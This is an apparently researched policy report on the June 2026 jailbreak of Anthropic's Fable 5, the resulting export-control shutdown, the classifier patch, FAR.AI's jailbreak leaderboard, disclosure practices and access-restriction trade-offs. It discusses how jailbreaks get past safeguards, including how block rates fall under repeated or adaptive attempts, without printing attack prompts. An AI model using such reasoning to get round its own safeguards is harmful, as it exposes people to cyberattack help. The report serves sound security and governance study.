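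Outside opinion was divided. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She is independent of Anthropic, although Anthropic chose to show her the report. Techzine agreed that the bypass was minor at most, but acknowledged knowing little about the details.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the matter as more serious. It says researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. It also says the government acted after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. According to Axios, Anthropic officials had argued to the administration that the technique was simple and that other models could do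 the same.

Both descriptions of the output can be true, because a list of flaws is useful to an attacker even when free models can produce it. CNAS describes what the output could help someone do, while Anthropic measured how much it added to what people could already do.

### The patch and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the reported behaviour and had it ready by 30 June, less than three weeks after the government's order. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

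The 99% block rate was measured on a fixed set of prompts using one known technique, and the adaptive attacks described in the previous section show how far such rates can fall once attackers change their prompts. Even with the original prompt, if a classifier blocked exactly 99% of independent attempts, a user who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one reply through. That matters less if the replies that get through are as vague as Anthropic says.

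According to Anthropic, CAISI found that the old safeguards were already strong. If they were, the patch may have added little protection against serious attacks.

The new classifier flagged more harmless requests from programmers, though Anthropic didn't publish how many more. Some increase was hard to avoid because the technique looked so much like an ordinary request to repair code. Once the public could use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws, much of what the Amazon researchers had obtained was probably permitted. This fits Anthropic's view that it was never very dangerous, but also suggests that programmers put up with the extra interruptions for a small gain in security.

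FAR.AI published an independent test of Fable 5 on 29 July in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It searched for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cybersecurity. It did not examine the Amazon technique. FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each of four models.

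| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The $14,200 seems to be what FAR.AI had spent without finding a jailbreak. As with the 1,000 hours of red-teaming, a failed search of that size is consistent with an average cost as low as $4,700 per jailbreak, which would still be 17 times the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test is good evidence that known techniques don't give broad access to Fable 5's withheld abilities, but it can't show how much access a narrow trick like the Amazon prompt gives.

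### Developers grading themselves

A provider that grades a jailbreak of its own model has a reason to grade it low, because a high grade could force it to withdraw a product. Anthropic also judged the earlier jailbreak claim covered in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Techzine objects more broadly that Anthropic is trying to write the rules for the whole industry.

Anthropic can answer that it reviewed the evidence in the Amazon report with the government and with Amazon, so the people who found the bypass could dispute Anthropic's conclusions. It has also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently.

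Under the Forum's framework, no single company sets the rules, but the Forum's members are themselves developers. Tom's Hardware calls the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft, though it notes that nobody has confirmed whether Anthropic helped write it.

People who report jailbreaks have interests too. 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines We Already Had 11* claims that 11 jailbreaks from the firm's catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of release. 0DIN sells security services, so it benefits when customers think models are easy to break. The number alone also doesn't show how dangerous the jailbreaks are, because all 11 might produce only information that a search engine would find.

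An outside grader who could see the prompts, replies and comparison tests would be the best remedy for bias on either side. Someone other than the developer could apply either framework. If two graders scored the same report separately, a large difference between them would show which score needed better evidence.

### A baseline that rises

If jailbreaks are graded by how much they add to what existing tools can do, danger can grow without any jailbreak receiving a high grade. Suppose attackers can complete 20 of 100 hacking tasks with existing tools. A jailbreak of a new model raises this to 25, which a grader calls a small gain. Once other models can do the same, 25 becomes the baseline, and a jailbreak of the next model raises it to 30. After ten such steps, attackers can complete 70 tasks, though no step added more than five.

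The Frontier Model Forum had recognised this problem before it wrote the framework. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the problem "risk creep" and compares moving baselines with fixed ones, without choosing between them. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

One model in FAR.AI's results costs $58 to break. If a grader counts what attackers can get from jailbroken competitors, that model helps set the baseline for every other model. The same jailbreak of Fable 5 could then receive a lower grade because another company had neglected its safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes the related point that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest frontier models people can reach.

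A moving baseline makes sense for deciding how urgently to patch a particular jailbreak, because blocking help available elsewhere inconveniences defenders and barely slows attackers. But a moving baseline is a poor way to judge whether AI is making attacks easier over time. A grader could give two scores, one against current tools and one against the tools of a fixed date. In the invented example, the tenth jailbreak would still add only five tasks to the current baseline, but 50 to the original one.

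### Where to report a jailbreak

A grading system is of little use if researchers don't report the jailbreaks they find. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

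Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, he and his co-authors describe an uneven experience in which companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. A researcher without those contacts would probably have more difficulty.

Reporting a jailbreak can also be risky for the researcher. To show that it works, the researcher has to send requests that the provider forbids, and the provider's monitoring may flag them as a real attack. To make reporting safe, the provider would need to promise not to ban or sue people who follow the reporting rules.

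Anthropic's main reply is a programme it launched on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, so most researchers cannot tell from this promise how long they will wait.

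The July draft may weaken the case for acting quickly on a confidential report. When a trusted researcher keeps a hard-to-find technique secret, the discoverability score falls to zero, which can lower the overall grade. If the researcher loses patience and publishes the technique, the score rises. Secrecy reduces the danger, but a criminal may have found the same technique independently, and the provider would have no way of knowing.

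Researchers who find ordinary software flaws often give the company a deadline, commonly 90 days, and then publish. The threat of publication pressures the company to fix the flaw. Deadlines suit jailbreaks less well because, as Anthropic points out, software flaws are generally easier to patch. A jailbreak that exploits something basic about how a model follows instructions might still work after 90 days, and publishing the prompt would let anyone use it. A researcher could instead publish the report's date and severity grade but keep the prompt secret. Outsiders could then see how long the provider was taking without learning how to carry out the attack.

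## Switching a model off for everyone or keeping a narrow rule

A provider ordered to exclude some users may be unable to identify them in time. It can close the model to everyone, or keep it open and accept that some excluded people will get in. Anthropic faced this choice in June 2026 and had only a few hours to decide.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected.

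On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' jailbreak during a call with White House officials about another subject. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

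Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. The deadline passed, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

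Lutnick's letter set a licensing rule and did not order a shutdown. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The rule therefore covered Americans abroad and foreigners in the United States, except green card holders there. Lutnick warned that breaking the rule could bring criminal and civil penalties.

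Senior Anthropic engineers had reached Washington by Sunday, but the talks were at an impasse two days later. On 23 June an Anthropic customer sued the government. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

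Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, a little over 18 days after the shutdown. It started with its own services and promised to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as soon as it could. It was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce.

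### Why the shutdown was quick and certain

A provider can shut a model down without knowing anything about its users. It stops serving the model to every account, then sends a few requests to confirm that they fail. Borrowed logins, forged passports and jailbreaks don't work on a model that isn't running. The provider then only has to control access by its own staff, some of whom may still be able to reach the weights.

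Anthropic could have applied part of the narrow rule almost as quickly by blocking foreign IP addresses. That would have stopped most users abroad that evening, but not foreign persons inside the United States. If the service had 20 million users there and 5% were foreign persons, one million people the rule excluded would have kept their access, and the government could have treated each person's access as an unlicensed export.

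To exclude those people, Anthropic would have had to ask all 20 million users for proof of their status. If it could check 500,000 people a day, this would have taken 40 days, more than twice as long as the shutdown lasted. Users would have had no access until they passed the check, so even an accurate nationality rule would at first have shut out nearly everyone.

The rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Froman concludes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that it would be nearly impossible to enforce such distinctions quickly for a widely used product.

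### Why approved organisations came back first

The second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic no longer had to know each user's nationality, only which customer held the account, which it already knew.

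Anthropic and the government had also used access lists before. Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to 12 launch partners in April and then to about 40 more American software companies, in consultation with security agencies. Herrera and Nolan report that some weeks before the June order, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it.

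That list later caused its own dispute. Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. News reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any ties. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

A list can also fail to keep outsiders away. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that unauthorised people reached the restricted model in April using information from a data breach. Approved organisations can't be sure of keeping their access, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. A power company that organised its defences around Mythos 5 could lose access to the model without warning.

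A list could not have done the same for Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The exemption did not change the restrictions on that model, and Anthropic never enforced the nationality rule user by user. Fable 5 became available again only when the government dropped the rule, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report.

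### The arguments over the order

Lutnick wrote of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through someone else, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

There was some basis for this fear. Anthropic blocks access from inside China, but it says operators linked to Alibaba had got past the block with fraudulent accounts. But a rule against foreign persons is a weak defence against an intelligence service, which could steal an American's account or pay an American to send its requests. The shutdown prevented this only because Anthropic went further than the letter required.

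Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee in July. BIS administers export controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler denied the order was based on a phone call and said it followed from the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre.

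The order could have been reasonable even if CAISI considered the original safeguards strong, as Anthropic says, because an intelligence service with months to attack them could still break them. But Kessler cited no test results in the exchange that S&P Global reported, so his claim is hard to assess.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic. He said a partner that both sides trusted had found a way through the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks thought the refusal was inconsistent for a company that had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

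Anthropic had no quick fix on 12 June because the new classifier was not ready until the end of the month, but it could have paused Fable 5 voluntarily. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A pause of a few days would have disrupted users less than the shutdown did. But if Anthropic is right that officials gave no details of the threat, it couldn't have known what it had to do before restoring access.

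Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a widely used commercial model, and that applying this standard across the industry would stop almost every new model. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants the process set out in law, with clear and fair rules based on technical facts.

Most of the security researchers who spoke publicly agreed with Anthropic. More than a hundred cyber and technology executives asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They wrote that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences before attackers learned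 to use such models fully, and that the order left them less time to do so.

Some of these critics worked for companies that wanted the models back. The more useful evidence comes from two people who had examined the research. Katie Moussouris told Axios that the Amazon researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

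The two sides were partly applying different tests. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an *incremental-risk* approach, under which a government controls a model only if the model adds materially to what an adversary can already do. Under a *capability-based* approach, a sensitive ability is enough to justify control, even if other models have it too.

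Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is an incremental-risk argument. A test based on incremental risk avoids burdening American companies with controls that deny an adversary very little. But governments can't take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. Hoefer adds that a capability-based test is easier to administer because officials don't have to track what every other model can do. Such a test could also cover nearly every frontier model.

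Anthropic and the administration also looked at different evidence. Anthropic examined what the Amazon prompt had extracted, which other models could also produce. Officials worried about the full abilities of Mythos 5, which the same safeguards protected, and took one weakness in them as a sign that there could be larger ones. The evidence about the prompt favours Anthropic. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak in July also counts against the officials' fear, but they couldn't have known about it in June, and FAR.AI published the result after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards.

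### Whether a hosted model's reply is an export

The government normally lists the goods and technologies it controls in public rules. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these powers to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

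The letter could cover ordinary users only if giving them access to a hosted model counts as an export. For users inside the United States, access is a deemed export only if the company *releases* controlled technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chatbot's reply probably isn't such a release. The user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone doesn't count.

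Earlier guidance supports this reading. In three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules if no technology or source code was transferred. All three were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to a release, because a foreign laboratory can use a model's replies to train a copy. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into *object code* that it can run. Giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can slowly work back from it to source code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation shouldn't count as a release either. The comparison is persuasive about the current rules, but it doesn't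 show that distillation is harmless.

Rozenshtein finds the government's case stronger for some parts of a model than for others. The weights are plainly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees but not ordinary users. Some replies might also count as technology if they contained information needed to develop or use equipment for cyberattacks, but a reply such as a soup recipe would not.

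A ban on all foreign access is harder to justify on this basis, since most replies are closer to the recipe. Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards can't reliably stop the dangerous replies, so the legal question depends partly on how well the classifiers work. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their replies could help develop.

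In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control foreign users' remote access to American technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't give the government this power. The bill is reasonable evidence of that but not proof, because legislators sometimes write a law to settle doubt about what existing law already allows.

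Anthropic could also plausibly defend itself by citing an exception for software that is already widely available, according to Harvard Law Review. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Free-speech law may be another obstacle, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

#### The lawsuit and what followed

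The case filed on 23 June could have settled some of these questions. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, employs developers who are Canadian and work from Canada. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion told the court that it had instantly lost its main development tool and could never recover the ground it was losing to competitors. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers.

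The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion voluntarily dropped its claims, Sawicki reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether a hosted model's reply is an export.

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties had also asked for the evidence behind the order and the conditions for lifting it. They also asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that the law sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler told the House committee a month later that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter didn't require one.

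In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed wider power over remote services, but the claim concerned access to computer chips. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a significant exception to the bureau's earlier advice that providing computing capacity is not an export.

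Suppliers need a US licence if they know that buyers will use their chips to give companies from China or certain other countries remote access to a large amount of computing power. This licensing rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for such companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule doesn't settle whether a model's answer to a Canadian programmer's question is an export, but the Commerce Department might still cite it in a future dispute over hosted models.

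### Other ways to withdraw access

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, to about 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved. The government had asked for this limit, and OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Ordinary users had the model by August.

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, removed open-ended chat for users under 18 but kept it for adults. It announced the change in October 2025, under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, to take effect by 25 November. Until then it limited under-18s' chats to two hours a day. It also introduced age checks.

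The table compares these choices with the two stages of the June case and with Anthropic's block on China.

| Restriction | Who lost access | Speed | What people could evade | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, shut down | Everyone | Under five hours after the letter | Nothing | Returned worldwide after a little over 18 days |
| Mythos 5, approved organisations only | Customers not on the list | Two weeks to agree the list | The login of an approved organisation | Talks on wider access continued after 30 June |
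| GPT-5.6 Sol, approved customers only | Nobody, but the public had to wait | In force at release | Approved customers could pass on replies | Ordinary users had it by August |
| Character.AI, no open-ended chat for minors | Users under 18 | About four weeks | A false age or an adult's account | Announced without an end date |
| Anthropic's block on China | Users in China | Hours, for a block on IP addresses | Proxies and fraudulent accounts | Still in force in June 2026 |

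OpenAI's limit caused the least disruption because nobody depended on the model yet. Legion, by contrast, said Fable 5 had become its main development tool in the roughly three days it was available. A provider that expects a government to object therefore has good reason to start with a small group and expand, though the public goes without the model's benefits in the meantime.

Character.AI could use a narrow rule because it set its own deadline and could correct mistakes gradually. If a fifteen-year-old got past the age check for a week, that would be a failure, but not a criminal export. Anthropic had neither advantage in June. The block on China is quick to apply and causes permitted users little trouble, but it is too easy to evade if one successful intruder can do great damage.

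### A rule for deciding

A provider can compare the cost of switching a model off with the cost of keeping it open under a rough check. Suppose it needs T days to build an accurate check. While the model stays open, the provider faces three daily costs:

- H is the expected harm from excluded people who get through.
- E is the expected legal penalty, meaning the chance of a penalty each day multiplied by its size.
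- R is the loss to permitted users whom the rough check wrongly rejects.

If the provider switches the model off, permitted users lose an amount v on the first day. Their daily loss then grows by g each day, because projects fall behind and customers move to competitors. Over T days the totals are:

Cost of staying open = T × (H + E + R)

Cost of switching off = T × v + g × T × (T − 1) / 2

Dividing both by T shows that switching off is cheaper when:

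v + g × (T − 1) / 2 < H + E + R

Suppose switching the model off for everyone loses $2 million on the first day, and the daily loss grows by $0.5 million each day. Under the narrow rule, leakage causes $1 million of harm a day and wrongful rejections cost $0.5 million. A 1% daily chance of a $450 million penalty adds an expected $4.5 million, so keeping the narrow rule has an expected cost of $6 million a day.

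| Days needed to build the check | Cost of switching off | Cost of staying open |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $7.5 million | $18 million |
| 10 | $42.5 million | $60 million |
| 17 | $102 million | $102 million |
| 30 | $277.5 million | $180 million |

With these figures, the provider should switch the model off if it can build the check in less than 17 days. If building takes longer, the loss to permitted users grows enough that the rough check is the better choice.

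Staying open becomes cheaper than shutting down if the government agrees in writing to tolerate a rough check for a month, because the expected penalty disappears. Staying open then costs $1.5 million a day, less than even the first day of a shutdown. A short grace period, instead of the 90 minutes Anthropic had, could therefore spare permitted users the whole interruption.

A small chance of a disaster can favor switching the model off for everyone. Suppose there is also a one-in-1,000 chance each day that a hostile government gets in and causes $20 billion of damage. This adds $20 million a day to the expected harm, so switching off costs less if the check takes less than 97 days. Much of the dispute in June was about the size of this risk. Lutnick thought it was unacceptable, while Anthropic thought the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

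The formula depends on the chance of a disaster, which nobody can estimate with much precision. A company also can't treat a criminal penalty as just another business cost, so if keeping the model available would plainly break the law, the company has to switch it off or get permission. The formula is more useful to the officials who write the order and to providers who restrict a model voluntarily.

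The provider also has to guess how long the restriction will last. The government dropped its June rule after 18 days, so any nationality check that took longer than that to build would have been ready too late.

### Preparation that shortens the wait

In the example, building the check in three days instead of 30 reduces the cost of switching the model off from $277.5 million to $7.5 million. The provider can do much of this work before it receives any order.

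The provider can build separate controls for each model, country, customer and group of employees, and practise using them. Then, if an order covers only foreign users of one model, staff won't have to write new software the same evening. The controls also have to work for customers who buy access through a cloud company, so the provider can agree in advance with Amazon or Google who will block an account and how quickly.

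For business customers, the provider can keep an up-to-date record of each organisation, its administrator and the checks it makes on its staff. The government could then approve organisations from an existing list, much as it did for Mythos 5, but perhaps in days instead of two weeks.

Members of the public could choose to verify their status in advance. The provider would need to record their citizenship or residence status as well as their identity. If one million of the 20 million American users in the earlier example had done this, the provider could reopen the model to those who qualified as soon as it had applied the rule. Programmers who depend on the model would have a reason to take part, and others would not have to share their documents.

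A tested fallback reduces a customer's loss but doesn't shorten the wait. The June order left Anthropic's other models available, so a customer whose software could switch to Opus 4.8 lost only the difference between the two models. That would lower the customer's first-day loss and give them less reason to move to a competitor.

Providers and governments can also agree on what evidence they will need. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help test them. The president's executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary process for developers to share a model up to 30 days before release.

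The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but this was not enough to prevent the June shutdown. Anthropic and the government had not agreed which findings would justify withdrawing the model or what would allow it to return. Hoefer identifies the same gap and proposes a published standard that links test results to particular restrictions. Under such a standard, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could have argued about whether the Amazon prompt met a known threshold. A provider could also prepare the matching restriction in advance, whether a list of approved organisations, a country-level block or a complete shutdown.
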